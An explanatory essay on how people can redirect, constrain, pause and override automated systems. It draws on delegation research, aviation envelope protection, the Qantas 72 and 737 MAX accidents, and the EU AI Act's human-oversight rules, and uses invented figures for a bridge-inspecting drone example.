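Suppose one operator is supervising four drones that are photographing the piers of a road bridge to check for cracks. A work crew puts up scaffolding at the third pier. The drones are working properly, but they should now stay away from that pier until the crew leaves. If the system has only a start button and a switch to manual flight, the operator must either let a drone fly among the workers or take over. Flying one drone by hand takes all the operator's attention, so the other three must carry on unwatched or hover until their batteries run low. When taking over disrupts the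 rest of the work this much, people may let automation continue even when they can see it is doing the wrong thing.

### Six levels of intervention

The table shows what the operator could do with better controls. All the figures for the drones in this section are invented.

| Level | What the operator asks for | What it costs the operator | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find cracks 0.3 mm wide, down from 0.9 mm | Seconds to say, longer to check the result | A planner that can turn a goal into flights |
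| Plan | Do the third pier last | Understanding the present plan | A plan that people can edit, and a way to recalculate the rest |
| Constraint | Stay 20 meters from the scaffolding | Thinking ahead, and removing the rule later | A check on every movement |
| Single step | Photograph that corner again from the left | Full attention to one drone | Detailed commands, and a way back to the plan |
| Pause | Hold position | Deciding what to do next before time runs out | A state in which the drone can safely wait |
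| Stop | End the inspection and land | The unfinished work | A safe way to end, and a record of what is done |

Operators can give a new goal more quickly than any other instruction, but its consequences can be large. If an operator asks the drones to find cracks a third as wide with the same camera, each photograph can cover only a third of the width and a third of the height, so the drones need nine times as many photographs. An inspection that took 200 photographs now takes 1,800, and the operator should see the new total before the drones set off again.

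A single-step command is more useful if the automation resumes its plan afterwards. Having the drone photograph the corner and then rejoin its plan takes half a minute of the operator's time, but if the drone drops the plan as soon as someone intervenes, the operator has in effect taken over.

Pausing also has a drawback, because a hovering drone uses its battery. If a drone can fly for 24 minutes, has flown for 12, needs 4 to get home and must keep 3 in reserve, the operator has 24 − 12 − 4 − 3 = 5 minutes to decide. The display should count those minutes down, and the drone should fly home when they run out.

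Miller's *Delegation Architectures* treats such instructions to unmanned military vehicles as delegation, modeled on how a manager assigns work to a subordinate. The supervisor keeps the responsibility and the matching authority, and decides how much detail to give. Miller lists five things a supervisor can provide: a goal, a full or partial plan, things to avoid, things the work must include, and a policy for which outcomes to prefer. The list covers ways of assigning work, so it does not include pausing or stopping.

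Automation that is given a goal should reach it by any available means, whereas automation that is given a plan should follow the steps regardless of the outcome. Either way, it must report when it can't comply. For example, if fog hides the second pier, a drone with a fixed route completes the route and brings back useless pictures of that pier, but a drone with the goal of photographing every pier returns to it later.

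### Calling a play

People can move between these levels only if they and the software describe the job in the same terms. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, argue that delegation requires a shared task model, which divides the work into tasks and subtasks so that a supervisor can delegate at any level. They call their design Playbook, after a sports team's book of rehearsed plays. When a coach calls a play by name, the players know roughly what it involves and work out the details on the field.

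Miller describes a prototype for planning unmanned combat aircraft missions. The user first picks one of three plays, such as "airfield denial". In the shared model, this play always contains a flight in, an attack and a flight out. The user must then supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, mostly by pointing at a map.

At that stage, the user can press "Finish Plan" and leave the rest to an automated planner, or open any part of the plan to specify it in more detail. For the flight to the target, for example, the user can choose between flying in formation and flying dispersed, with further options for takeoff and each leg of the route. The menus contain only options that are feasible at the time. The planner fills in whatever the user has left blank, or reports that it can't, perhaps because the aircraft don't have enough fuel to reach the target. As few as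 five selections can produce a workable plan for several aircraft.

A bridge inspector with a similar system could call "inspect bridge", open the part of the plan for the third pier, move it to the end and leave everything else alone.

Miller and his colleagues built the prototype for planning before takeoff, which limited its use for redirection, and were still working on a version for aircraft in flight. Planning in flight is harder because the model must keep track of what has already happened. For instance, an aircraft that is already circling should skip the takeoff when someone assigns it a new mission. Users also could not yet define a new top-level play, so they had to adapt an existing one to any situation the designers had not foreseen.

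Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that people can't follow everything automation does and still save effort, so what it reports should depend on what they delegated. An operator who chose the order of the piers needs to hear about every change to it, but one who left the order to the drones does not.

### The RoboFlag experiments

Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, tested a simple form of Playbook in three experiments. They used RoboFlag, a simulated game in which one person directs up to eight robots to capture the flag of an opposing team of the same size. Players could steer robots manually by choosing points for them to move to (waypoint control), or they could call automated plays.

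In the first experiment, players could not predict whether their opponents would attack or defend. The delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened the missions. In the second, players performed best when they could use both plays and manual control as they saw fit, though they rated their workload slightly higher.

The second result bears directly on the all-or-nothing choice because a play is a prepared response that can be wrong for what the opponents are doing. A player who has only plays can't adjust it, and one who has only waypoints must direct every robot in detail. However, this was a game with simulated robots, where a bad decision does little harm, and Parasuraman and colleagues call their results initial evidence.

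### Whether more controls lead to more mistakes

Every additional control is one more thing to choose, misuse or forget. The third RoboFlag experiment comes closest to testing this objection. Furukawa's *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* describes the experiment's eight interfaces, which differed in how detailed the commands were and how many robots each command covered. A "super-play" is a strategy for several robots, such as offense or defense.

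| Commands available | One robot at a time | All robots at once | Any number the player picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Plays | Tested | | Tested |
| Super-plays | | Tested | Tested |
| All three kinds | | | Tested |

With four robots, players did better with the flexible interfaces. That advantage disappeared with eight robots, and players rated their workload significantly higher.

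Furukawa, who took part in the study, suspects that choosing among so many options used up the time that flexibility saved. This is plausible, since a player can form 15 different groups from four robots and 255 from eight. To examine the idea, he simulated each interface 1,000 times with each team size. The estimated workload was high for the interface with every option, particularly with eight robots. However, he had assumed that more options slow decisions and that larger teams need more frequent intervention. He also changed the assumed rate of intervention for two interfaces after the first results were well below the players' ratings. The simulation therefore shows that his explanation fits the ratings, but it partly assumed that explanation.

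The workload ratings also count against a simple version of the objection, because players found waypoint-only interfaces more demanding than those that offered only plays or only super-plays. Specifying every movement was a burden, so removing the higher-level commands would not have made the job easier.

An interface could cause more slips and still win more games, so overall performance can hide individual mistakes. Evidence about slips has to come from other sources, such as the Strasbourg crash, where the likely problem was a selector whose digits meant different things in two modes. That is an argument against giving one control two meanings, however many controls there are. Rarely used controls can also be worth keeping, as IHMC's joint-by-joint arm control was in the robotics competition. Designers can hide these detailed controls until someone asks for them, as Playbook does, and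 show what a command will do before it takes effect. Neither measure helps much if one person has too many robots to supervise.

### Rules set in advance

An operator can save effort during the job by first setting standing constraints, which are rules that limit whatever the agent does. If the drones must stay 20 meters from the scaffolding, the operator does not have to check every flight near the third pier.

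Miller gives the example of a supervisor who forbids aircraft to fly through a certain valley or use a certain munition. The planner should then produce only plans that avoid both. His prototype did not yet support such prohibitions, though he expected that adding them would need only a modest change. In his scheme, the automation complies "if possible" and reports when it can't. A designer has to decide whether that is strict enough. If a rule protects workers, the drone should abandon the photograph when it can't keep its distance from them.

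A policy, in Miller's sense, is looser. It gives each kind of outcome a value, and the system adds up the values to compare its options. Miller and his colleagues applied this to battlefield communications, dividing limited bandwidth according to a commander's priorities. (This is narrower than the sense in which Klein and his co-authors use the word.)

Suppose the operator's policy subtracts 3 points for every pier the drones miss and 2 points for every flight across the open road. One plan covers all the piers but crosses the road once, so it scores −2. Another stays off the road but misses a pier, so it scores −3. The system chooses the first plan and flies the drones over the traffic. If the operator meant that the drones should never cross the road, the policy should have been a constraint instead, because a policy always trades one outcome against another. A policy can, however, guide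 choices in situations nobody anticipated. The point values are hard to set well, so the system should show the operator a few of the choices they would lead to.

Constraints can also outlive their purpose. If the crew removes the scaffolding at noon and the rule stays, the drones will skip the third pier for no reason. Each constraint should have an expiry time or appear in a list that the operator can see, and the system should tell the operator which constraint is blocking a plan. Checking constraints in software separate from the planner also helps, because a planning mistake then can't break them. Whether the operator can order a drone across the boundary is a question of authority.

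### Stopping partway through

Stopping an automated action partway can leave the system in a worse state than either not starting it or finishing it. On Flight 006, disconnecting the autopilot released the control wheel, which the autopilot had been holding near its limit.

Suppose one of the drones also has to glue a crack sensor to a pier. It takes 10 seconds to reach the wall, 30 to press the sensor in place while the glue sets and 5 to back away. A pier with no sensor is safe, and so is one with a firmly attached sensor. A sensor hanging by half-set glue above a road is not. The right response to a stop command therefore depends on when it arrives:

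| When the operator presses stop | What the drone should do |
|---|---|
| On the way to the wall | Back away with the sensor |
| First 10 seconds of pressing, while the glue is wet | Take the sensor off and back away |
| Last 20 seconds of pressing | Finish pressing, then back away |
| After backing away | Fly home; a crew must remove the sensor if nobody wants it there |

A safe pause point is a moment when the agent can wait without causing harm. This task has one just before the drone touches the wall and another after it has backed away. Removing the sensor while the glue is wet is a rollback, which restores the earlier state. Once the glue has set, the drone can't do that, and someone has to take a compensating action, which offsets an effect that nobody can reverse. Refunding a payment and sending a correction after a mistaken email are also compensating actions. They rarely compensate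 completely; for example, the recipient has still read the mistaken email.

For longer jobs, the designer can list an undo for each step that has one. If someone stops the job partway, the system undoes the completed steps in reverse order, because later steps may rely on earlier ones. Any step that can't be undone should come as late as possible, with a pause just before it. The system also needs a record of completed steps that survives the stop, or nobody will know what to undo. The undo steps can fail too, so they need as much testing as the job itself.

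A safe stop in the sensor task can take up to 25 seconds, which is too long if the drone is about to hit someone. So the operator also needs an emergency stop that cuts the motors and lets the drone fall. The two controls should look different, and each should show what it would do at that moment.

Some systems act too fast for people to stop them manually in time. WatersTechnology's *Should Kill Switches be Fully Automated?* reports the views of Lauer, a former high-frequency trader who has advocated automatic monitoring since a technology breakdown at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. He argues that people lack the capacity to monitor such complex systems, so computers have to monitor other computers. An automatic stop can limit the damage, but it needs the same safe stopping points as a manual one, and people may still have to deal with any unfinished work.

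### How often people step in when software fails

The VOID, a collection of public software incident reports, gives some idea of how often recovery depends on people. For *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) searched more than 10,000 of its reports for terms such as "automation", "load balancer" (software that spreads requests across servers) and "retry storm" (a flood of repeated requests after failures), and found 459. She then labeled automation's role in them, such as detecting the problem, contributing to it or hindering the repair, which reduced the set to 189. People had to intervene in 75% of the incidents, or about 142 if the percentage refers to all 189.

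The figure covers only published reports, so it does not mean that automation needs human intervention three times out of four. When software recovers by itself and no customer notices, a company has little reason to publish a report, so successes are probably missing. Near misses seldom appear either. According to InfoQ's coverage of a VOID report, this is because they are harder to detect, they do not trigger a formal incident process, and publicity could damage a company's reputation. Near misses still required somebody to intervene, so leaving them out lowers the figure.

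The search terms also included "alert". Alerts are meant to call a person, so when someone responds to one, the automation has worked as intended. Public reports are also incomplete, as Recall's *Courtney Nash Discusses Incident Management, Automation, and the VOID Report* (2024), a summary of a podcast interview, acknowledges.

When a software incident involves automation and is serious enough to publish, people usually have to help with the recovery, so the means of intervening deserve as much care as the automation. Nash also found that automation can unexpectedly make an incident worse. For example, a program that restarts any stopped server will keep restarting a faulty one that an engineer is trying to take out of service. Turning the program off would leave all the other servers without protection. The engineer needs a way to suspend it for that one server, and to see that the suspension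 is still in force after the repair.

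## Settle who has the final say

In the bridge inspection, the operator's standing rule keeps every drone 20 meters from the scaffolding. Suppose a worker on the scaffolding collapses and the operator orders a drone to fly closer and look. The drone can obey, refuse or ask for confirmation, and its designer has to choose one in advance. The choice should depend partly on who will be responsible for the result.

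### The double bind

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods described the authority-responsibility double bind, in which people must answer for outcomes they can't control. His example was an imaginary computer consultant of a kind that engineers were then building. The machine prompts the user for data and works out a solution, which the user accepts or rejects. The user has the final say in principle, but Woods warned that in practice users may reject whatever the machine offers and look for reasons to call it unreliable, or they may stop judging its answers because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them.

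Giving in to the machine can be a reasonable response to the penalties people face. Suppose a user believes there is a probability q that the machine is wrong. Accepting a wrong answer costs the user F, and overriding a right one costs O. Overriding is then worthwhile only if

q > O ÷ (O + F)

If wrongly overriding the machine is as bad as wrongly letting it proceed, the user should override whenever the machine is more likely wrong than right. If an employer punishes a mistaken override nine times as heavily as a mistaken decision to let the machine proceed, the threshold rises from 50% to 90%, and a user who is 80% sure that the machine is wrong will let it go ahead.

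Woods compared this with calling in a human specialist, who normally takes over both the decision and the responsibility for it. He also quoted an account of a program that lays out integrated circuits. The program does everything except connect the last five wires, and the engineer must then finish the layout without knowing why the program placed anything where it did. Woods's article makes an argument and reports no experiment of its own, but it cites earlier reports of the double bind among users of decision aids and operators of automated plants.

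The double bind takes two forms that need different remedies. A person may lack the power to act, which a designer can fix by adding a control. Or the person may have the power but lack the information or time to use it, in which case another control helps little. FlightGlobal described airline pilots who had delegated authority to automation but still felt responsible, and were confident they could take back control on demand. Their confidence is justified only if they can tell when to do so.

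### Billings's principles for the cockpit

In the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) started from the premise that pilots will keep ultimate responsibility for safety. US regulations give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority to match. From this he derived several requirements. To command effectively, pilots must be involved in the operation, and to be involved they must be informed. They must also be able to monitor the automation, so it has to behave predictably. The automation should monitor the pilots too, and each must have information about the other's intentions.

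Billings also wanted limits on the automation's authority, and called automation that exceeds them "insubordinate". His example was an engine controller that cuts an engine to idle when it detects that the engine is spinning too fast, whether or not the other engines are working. Crews could not disable this feature, though a pilot with only one working engine might well choose to risk damaging it rather than lose its power.

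He advised designers not to stop pilots from exceeding normal operating limits without "truly compelling reasons". In one incident report, a crew avoided a collision by banking abruptly to 50 degrees. In several other cases, pilots exceeded the legal load limits, and nearly all of them recovered the aircraft, though with damage. The collision case is weaker support for his advice, because the fixed bank limit on Airbus airliners is 67 degrees and would have allowed the turn. The load cases are more relevant to the limits Airbus had built in.

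### Hard and soft limits

On a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers translate the pilot's control inputs into movements of the control surfaces. Flight envelope protection is software in those computers that keeps the plane within set limits. Airbus (2023) lists protections against stalling, overspeed, extreme pitch or bank, too little energy, and too high a load factor, which is the lift on the wings divided by the plane's weight, stated in g.

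Airbus uses hard limits. If the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the computers respond only as far as the limit allows. Boeing gave the 777 soft limits. Bartley (2001), a Boeing engineer, explains in the chapter *Boeing B-777* that the plane's protections deter pilots from exceeding a limit but don't prevent it. If a pilot rolls too far, an actuator pushes back on the control wheel, but the pilot can keep rolling by pushing harder than the actuator.

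In 1999, Aviation Today set out the opposing arguments of John Lauber, an Airbus safety executive, and Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who worked for the American pilots' union. The A320 holds pilots to 2.5 g, although its structure has a 50% safety margin above that. Rogers wanted a button on the stick that would release another half g at each press, up to 3.5 g. He argued that hitting the ground damages an aircraft more than overstressing it does. Lauber replied that the extra half g could turn an incipient stall into a full one, and that nobody had data on which to base training for such a button.

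The crew of China Airlines Flight 006 pulled about 5 g coming out of a dive. The maneuver tore off parts of the tail, but they landed safely, which supports leaving the choice to the pilot. Lauber said that the automation on an Airbus A340 would have given up altitude to gain speed as the plane slowed, so the crew would never have needed to pull 5 g. Rogers doubted that designers could prevent every such upset, and gave severe turbulence in another plane's wake as an example.

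Some arithmetic shows when Rogers's button would help. For a plane pulling out of a shallow dive, the height lost is roughly

height lost = v² × (1 − cos θ) ÷ (g × (n − 1))

where v is the speed, θ the dive angle, g the acceleration due to gravity and n the load factor. At 300 knots and 20 degrees, the plane loses about 320 feet at 2.5 g and 190 feet at 3.5 g. According to Aviation Today, the difference between surviving and dying in most collisions with terrain is about 100 feet, so an extra 130 feet could decide the matter.

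But a wing can produce n times the plane's weight only at √n times its stalling speed or faster. A plane that stalls at 150 knots can reach 2.5 g at 237 knots and 3.5 g only at 281. Below 281 knots, a pilot who pulled for 3.5 g would stall the plane, which was Lauber's objection. US rules hold most traffic below 10,000 feet to 250 knots, so in many encounters with terrain the plane would stall before it reached the software's load limit. The button would mainly help a crew that was low and unusually fast, or recovering from an upset at high speed.

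Airbus reports that loss-of-control accidents are 89% lower for the latest generation of airliners with envelope protection. Engines, training and displays, among other things, also changed between generations. Airbus counts Boeing's 777 and 787 among the aircraft with such protection, so the figure supports protection in general but doesn't show whether the limits should be hard or soft.

Regulators have accepted both hard and soft limits. In its *Special Conditions* (2014) for a Bombardier airliner, the FAA found no safety reason to prohibit a hard load limit, though it noted that some pilots had come to count on the capacity beyond the limit in emergencies. It also required the manufacturer to make the crew aware when the flight controls are close to the end of their authority, because pilots of such an aircraft can't feel this through the stick. SKYbrary's *SE040* recommends protection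 by "hard or soft limits".

### What an off switch has to do

Whatever the limits, airline pilots can always disconnect the autopilot. The rule that covers mode labels, Section 25.1329 in eCFR, also sets out how:

- Paragraph (a) requires quick disengagement controls for each pilot. The autopilot's must be on both control wheels and the autothrust's on the thrust levers, so that pilots can reach them while flying by hand.
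- Paragraph (b) covers a switch that does not work. Manufacturers must assess what would happen if a pilot commanded a disconnection and the system stayed on.
- Paragraph (d) limits the jolt. Under normal conditions, disengaging the automation may cause only a minor disturbance, one that the crew can easily handle and that does not significantly reduce safety margins.

In rare or abnormal conditions, paragraph (e) allows a larger disturbance, even one that may injure people on board, provided that recovery does not take exceptional skill or strength. Under paragraph (l), the autopilot may not create a hazard if the crew overpowers it by force instead of switching it off.

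These are good rules for any agent with an off switch, but they cover only the flight guidance system (the autopilot and related functions). Envelope protection is part of the flight controls and keeps working after the pilot disconnects the autopilot. In each of the airliner cases that follow, the autopilot was off when the software pushed the nose down.

### Qantas 72: limits that acted on false data

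On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 flying as Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet near Western Australia when one of the three units that measured its motion and the air around it began sending intermittent false values to other systems. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received many warnings, most of them false. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian accident investigators' final report, says that two minutes later the flight control computers responded to false spikes in the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) by pitching the plane down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured.

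The captain pulled back on his stick and reported that the plane did not respond at first. For that moment he was in the first form of the double bind, responsible for the aircraft but without power over its pitch. Yet a soft limit would probably not have spared most of the injured, because the command lasted less than two seconds and few pilots could have recognized it as false and overcome it in that time.

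Better checking of the data would have helped more, since the other two units were working normally. The computers' filter for bad readings ignored a spike for 1.2 seconds, but a second spike arriving just as that period ended could get through. Bartley describes a simpler method on the 777, which takes the middle value when three sources measure the same thing. If three units report angles of 2, 2 and 50 degrees, the middle value is 2, while the average is 18. But if two units fail in the same way, the middle value will be wrong.

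The case shows that a limit a person can't exceed is only as trustworthy as the data behind it, so a designer who removes the override has to put more effort into checking the sensors. It does not show that hard limits do more harm than good, because nobody can list the stalls they prevented.

### The 737 MAX: a power that crews could not use

The Boeing 737 MAX had conventional controls and no hard limits. It also had the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, when the angle of attack was too high. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. On 29 October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing 189 people. MCAS relied on a single angle of attack sensor, which gave wrong readings, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019).

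The pilots could stop MCAS. A switch on the control wheel moved the stabilizer back, and a pair of switches between the seats cut off its electric motor. But five seconds after a pilot released the wheel switch, MCAS could start again. Each activation moved the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, which took up to about nine seconds. If a pilot reversed only 2 degrees of each full activation, the stabilizer would be 2.5 degrees from its starting position after five activations, as if one had gone unanswered. The Lion Air crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control.

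The official Indonesian inquiry, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), traced much of this to an assumption about how pilots would respond. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes its finding that the assumptions about crew response and repeated activations "turned out to be incorrect". Boeing had followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, and had not tested repeated false activations in a simulator. The assumption determined the risk rating, and a lower rating allows a simpler design.

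Repeated activation also hid what was wrong. According to the investigators' findings, as reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the crew was coping with multiple alerts and constant radio calls while the nose kept dropping. The crew of the previous flight had met the same fault and used the checklist for a runaway stabilizer. Nobody recorded their use of the checklist in the aircraft's log, so the next crew did not know it had worked.

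Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people aboard, and regulators grounded the type worldwide, as The Independent recounts. By then Boeing had told airlines about the fault, so the Ethiopian pilots had information that the Lion Air crew had lacked. They cut off the electric motor and then had to turn the stabilizer by hand, but by that time the plane was flying too fast for them to move it.

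Soft limits or an off switch do not by themselves give people the final say. Rogers's case for an override depends on the pilot knowing what is pushing the nose down and having time to overrule it.

### Ground-collision avoidance: a machine that acts when the pilot cannot

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they have lost track of their height or passed out in a hard turn, and a warning can't help an unconscious pilot. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which continually predicts the plane's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the plane is about to run out of room to recover, the system rolls it upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited it with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016 the system pulled a student's plane out of a dive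 in Arizona after he passed out during a hard turn and his instructor called on him to recover.

The system's acceptance owes much to its designers' priorities, which were first to do no harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and only then to prevent collisions. It therefore acts later than an alert pilot would normally have pulled up, and the pilot can override it. Pilots will switch off a system that interrupts legitimate low flying.

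The count of saves leaves out any unnecessary pull-ups and depends on a judgment that each plane would have crashed, though that is easy to accept when an unconscious pilot is in a steep dive. There is a strong case for letting the machine act here because its task is narrow and the alternative is nearly always worse. A jet diving at 45 degrees and 500 knots loses about 600 feet every second, which leaves no time to get the pilot's permission. MCAS also acted without permission, but it used one sensor and could repeat its action for as long as a false reading lasted.

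### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for such accidents, as often happens, even when the operator had little real control. This protects the technology and the organizations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed sensors iced over, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the plane. Airbus notes that some combinations of failures can remove some or all of its planes' protections. This happened on Flight 447, so the pilots had no stall protection when they most needed it.

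Operators can still be at fault under Elish's argument. The Air France crew made serious errors, and the Lion Air investigators listed weaknesses in the pilots' manual flying and teamwork that had already shown up in training. The Independent reports that the Lion Air inquiry still put the primary blame on Boeing. An inquiry can do this only if it has evidence, such as flight recorder data, of what the automation was doing and what the crew could see. When an automated office assistant makes a bad decision, the only record may be a log showing that a person clicked "approve".

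Designers can record which component issued each command, what the display showed at the time and when the person's override took effect. They can also name who is responsible for each assumption about how quickly people will respond. Boeing took its assumption that pilots would respond within three seconds from regulatory guidance and applied it to a function that the pilots had never heard of. If tests show that people can't respond in the time allowed, the organization can redesign the function or accept responsibility for what it does, because writing "the user remains responsible" in the manual doesn't give the user more time or a better display.

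### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law now applies similar ideas to some kinds of software. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control certain machines. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

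- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output, and interpret that output correctly;
- decline to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Under the EU AI Act, when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organizations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

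These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

Article 14 addresses both forms of the double bind, since it requires understanding as well as a stop button. Critics doubt that the people it relies on can do the job. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the required oversight, and that the policies can make faulty tools look legitimate. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), object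 that the Act requires providers to make overseers aware of over-reliance, although system design and working conditions also cause it.

Article 14 also leaves out the figures that a designer would need. It gives no minimum time for an override, unlike UN Regulation 157 with its ten-second wait, and no proportion of errors that an overseer should catch. A provider could install a stop button, train the overseers and give each of them 20 seconds per case, and it would be hard to tell from the text alone whether their oversight was effective.

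### Questions to settle before release

The design team should answer these questions in writing for each function that can act on its own, and check the answers with the people who will use the system.

1. Who can override the function, and does the override also stop anything else that can issue the same command? A pilot who disconnected the autopilot on a 737 MAX had not disconnected MCAS.
2. What will that person see that shows an override is needed? If the answer is a warning, the test should include other alarms going off at the same time.
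3. How many seconds will the person have, and how long do people take when nobody has told them what to expect?
4. What happens after the override? The function may stay off, come back when the person lets go, or wait for someone to restart it.
5. Who answers for the result if the person acts, fails to act, or can't act in time?

The table gives invented answers for the inspection drones.

| Function | Who can override it | What the person sees | Time to decide | Who answers for the result |
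|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying 20 meters from the scaffolding | The operator, for one drone and one minute at a time | Live picture and distance to the nearest person | As long as the drone can hover | The operator for going closer; the manufacturer if the distance shown is wrong |
| Flying home on a low battery | The operator, until the reserve begins | Minutes of flight left | 5 minutes | The operator for any delay; the manufacturer for the estimate |
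| Dodging another aircraft | Nobody | A notice afterwards | Under 2 seconds | The manufacturer |

A drone flying at 4 meters per second covers the 20 meters in 5 seconds. An operator who is watching three other drones can't be relied on to prevent a collision, so the drone has to stop at the boundary by itself. While it hovers there, the operator has the authority to lift the rule for a collapsed worker.

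## Decide how much attention the automation may demand

A person watching four drones has limited attention to divide among them. Every display takes time to read and every control takes time to use, yet a main reason to automate a job is to save people's time. A designer who added every display and control described so far could produce a system that people understand and can redirect, but that saves them no work. Researchers disagree about whether this conflict gets worse or better as automation improves.

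### Why better automation may need more observability

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman, Woods and colleagues, 2013) divides autonomy into self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage by itself, and self-directedness, its freedom to act without outside control. A machine with more freedom than ability gets into situations it can't handle, while one with more ability than freedom is underused. NASA underused the early Mars rovers in this way, having a large team of engineers manage them in detail because a failure would have cost so much.

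Designers try to make machines more capable and more independent at the same time. But a highly capable machine that is mostly left alone does more that people never see, and they can't work well with it unless it keeps them informed. Woods calls a machine that fails to do so "strong silent automation".

The essay also argues that automating a task changes people's work without removing it. The owner of a household robot no longer does the chore but has to set goals, check progress and correct mistakes. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) likewise rejects the belief that military automation reduces the need for staff and training, since operators take on the extra job of monitoring it. Any time automation saves may not last. The "law of stretched systems" proposed by Woods and Erik Hollnagel holds that people use every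 improvement to work faster or take on more.

As evidence, Bradshaw and colleagues point out that people had crucial roles in nearly all of the most challenging deployments, such as military drones, planetary rovers and disaster robots. That is weak support for a general rule, because the hardest jobs are the most likely to need people. Bradshaw and colleagues accept that minimizing human involvement can make sense elsewhere, for example in some manufacturing jobs.

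### Why reliability may replace oversight

The opposing view is that a reliable enough machine does not need watching. The US Navy once based a program on the belief that more capable machines would let it run large ships with smaller crews. Cost is a strong reason to want less oversight. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent, while the language model's usage charges made up 20 to 25%. The figure is second-hand and covers a single agent, but at those proportions, halving the oversight cost would save about three times as much as halving the usage charges.

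A simple rule shows when a look at an agent's work pays for itself:

chance of a serious mistake × chance that the look catches it × cost of the mistake > cost of the look

Suppose checking one of an agent's jobs costs $2 of someone's time and catches half of all mistakes, and each mistake costs $400. If 5% of the jobs contain a mistake, each check prevents $10 of damage on average. If only 0.1% do, each check prevents 20 cents of damage, $1.80 less than it costs. The fighter jets' ground-collision system already acts without anyone checking each decision.

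The argument depends on the job staying the same. People tend to give a more reliable agent bigger jobs, and if a mistake now costs $40,000, a look is worth $20 even at the lower error rate. That rate also may not hold outside the conditions in which it was measured. Reliability can therefore replace a lot of oversight when the task and its surroundings are fixed, but much less when the agent's assignments keep growing. Reliability also doesn't help people who need to plan around the agent. Two colleagues who edit the same file need to know about each other's changes even if neither makes mistakes.

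### What happens when reliable automation fails

The value of checking the automation also depends on whether the person can still do anything useful when it fails. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments on this question in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As the degree of automation rose, people performed better in routine work and their workload tended to fall, but they understood the situation less well and did worse when the automation failed.

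The losses were most likely when automation went from analyzing information to choosing what to do. In the bridge inspection, the software would make that change if it went from marking possible cracks on the photographs to deciding which cracks need repair. An inspector who gets only the marks still has to judge each crack, and so keeps the knowledge needed to notice a bad decision.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the automation fails. If it saves 10 seconds on every routine case and adds 300 seconds to every failure, it saves time overall as long as it fails in fewer than one case in 31. That calculation is reasonable for sorting photographs, but not for flying an airliner, where seconds saved on ordinary flights can't make up for a crash.

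### Whether showing more adds to people's workload

Designers might expect a more observable agent to be more tiring to work with. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory developed the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which describes three levels of information that an agent can give. At the first level, the agent shows its goals, current actions and plans. The second adds its reasoning, and the third adds its predictions and their uncertainty.

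Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the transparency levels in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. Everyone completed eight missions at each level, and in three of every eight the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information such as the commander's intentions. As transparency increased, participants made better choices and trusted the agent more, with no increase in workload or response time.

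This is good evidence that an explanation can be worth the attention it takes when someone has to make a decision anyway. However, the participants considered one recommendation at a time, and reading about it was their job. An operator supervising four drones has to stop watching the other three to read one drone's reasoning.

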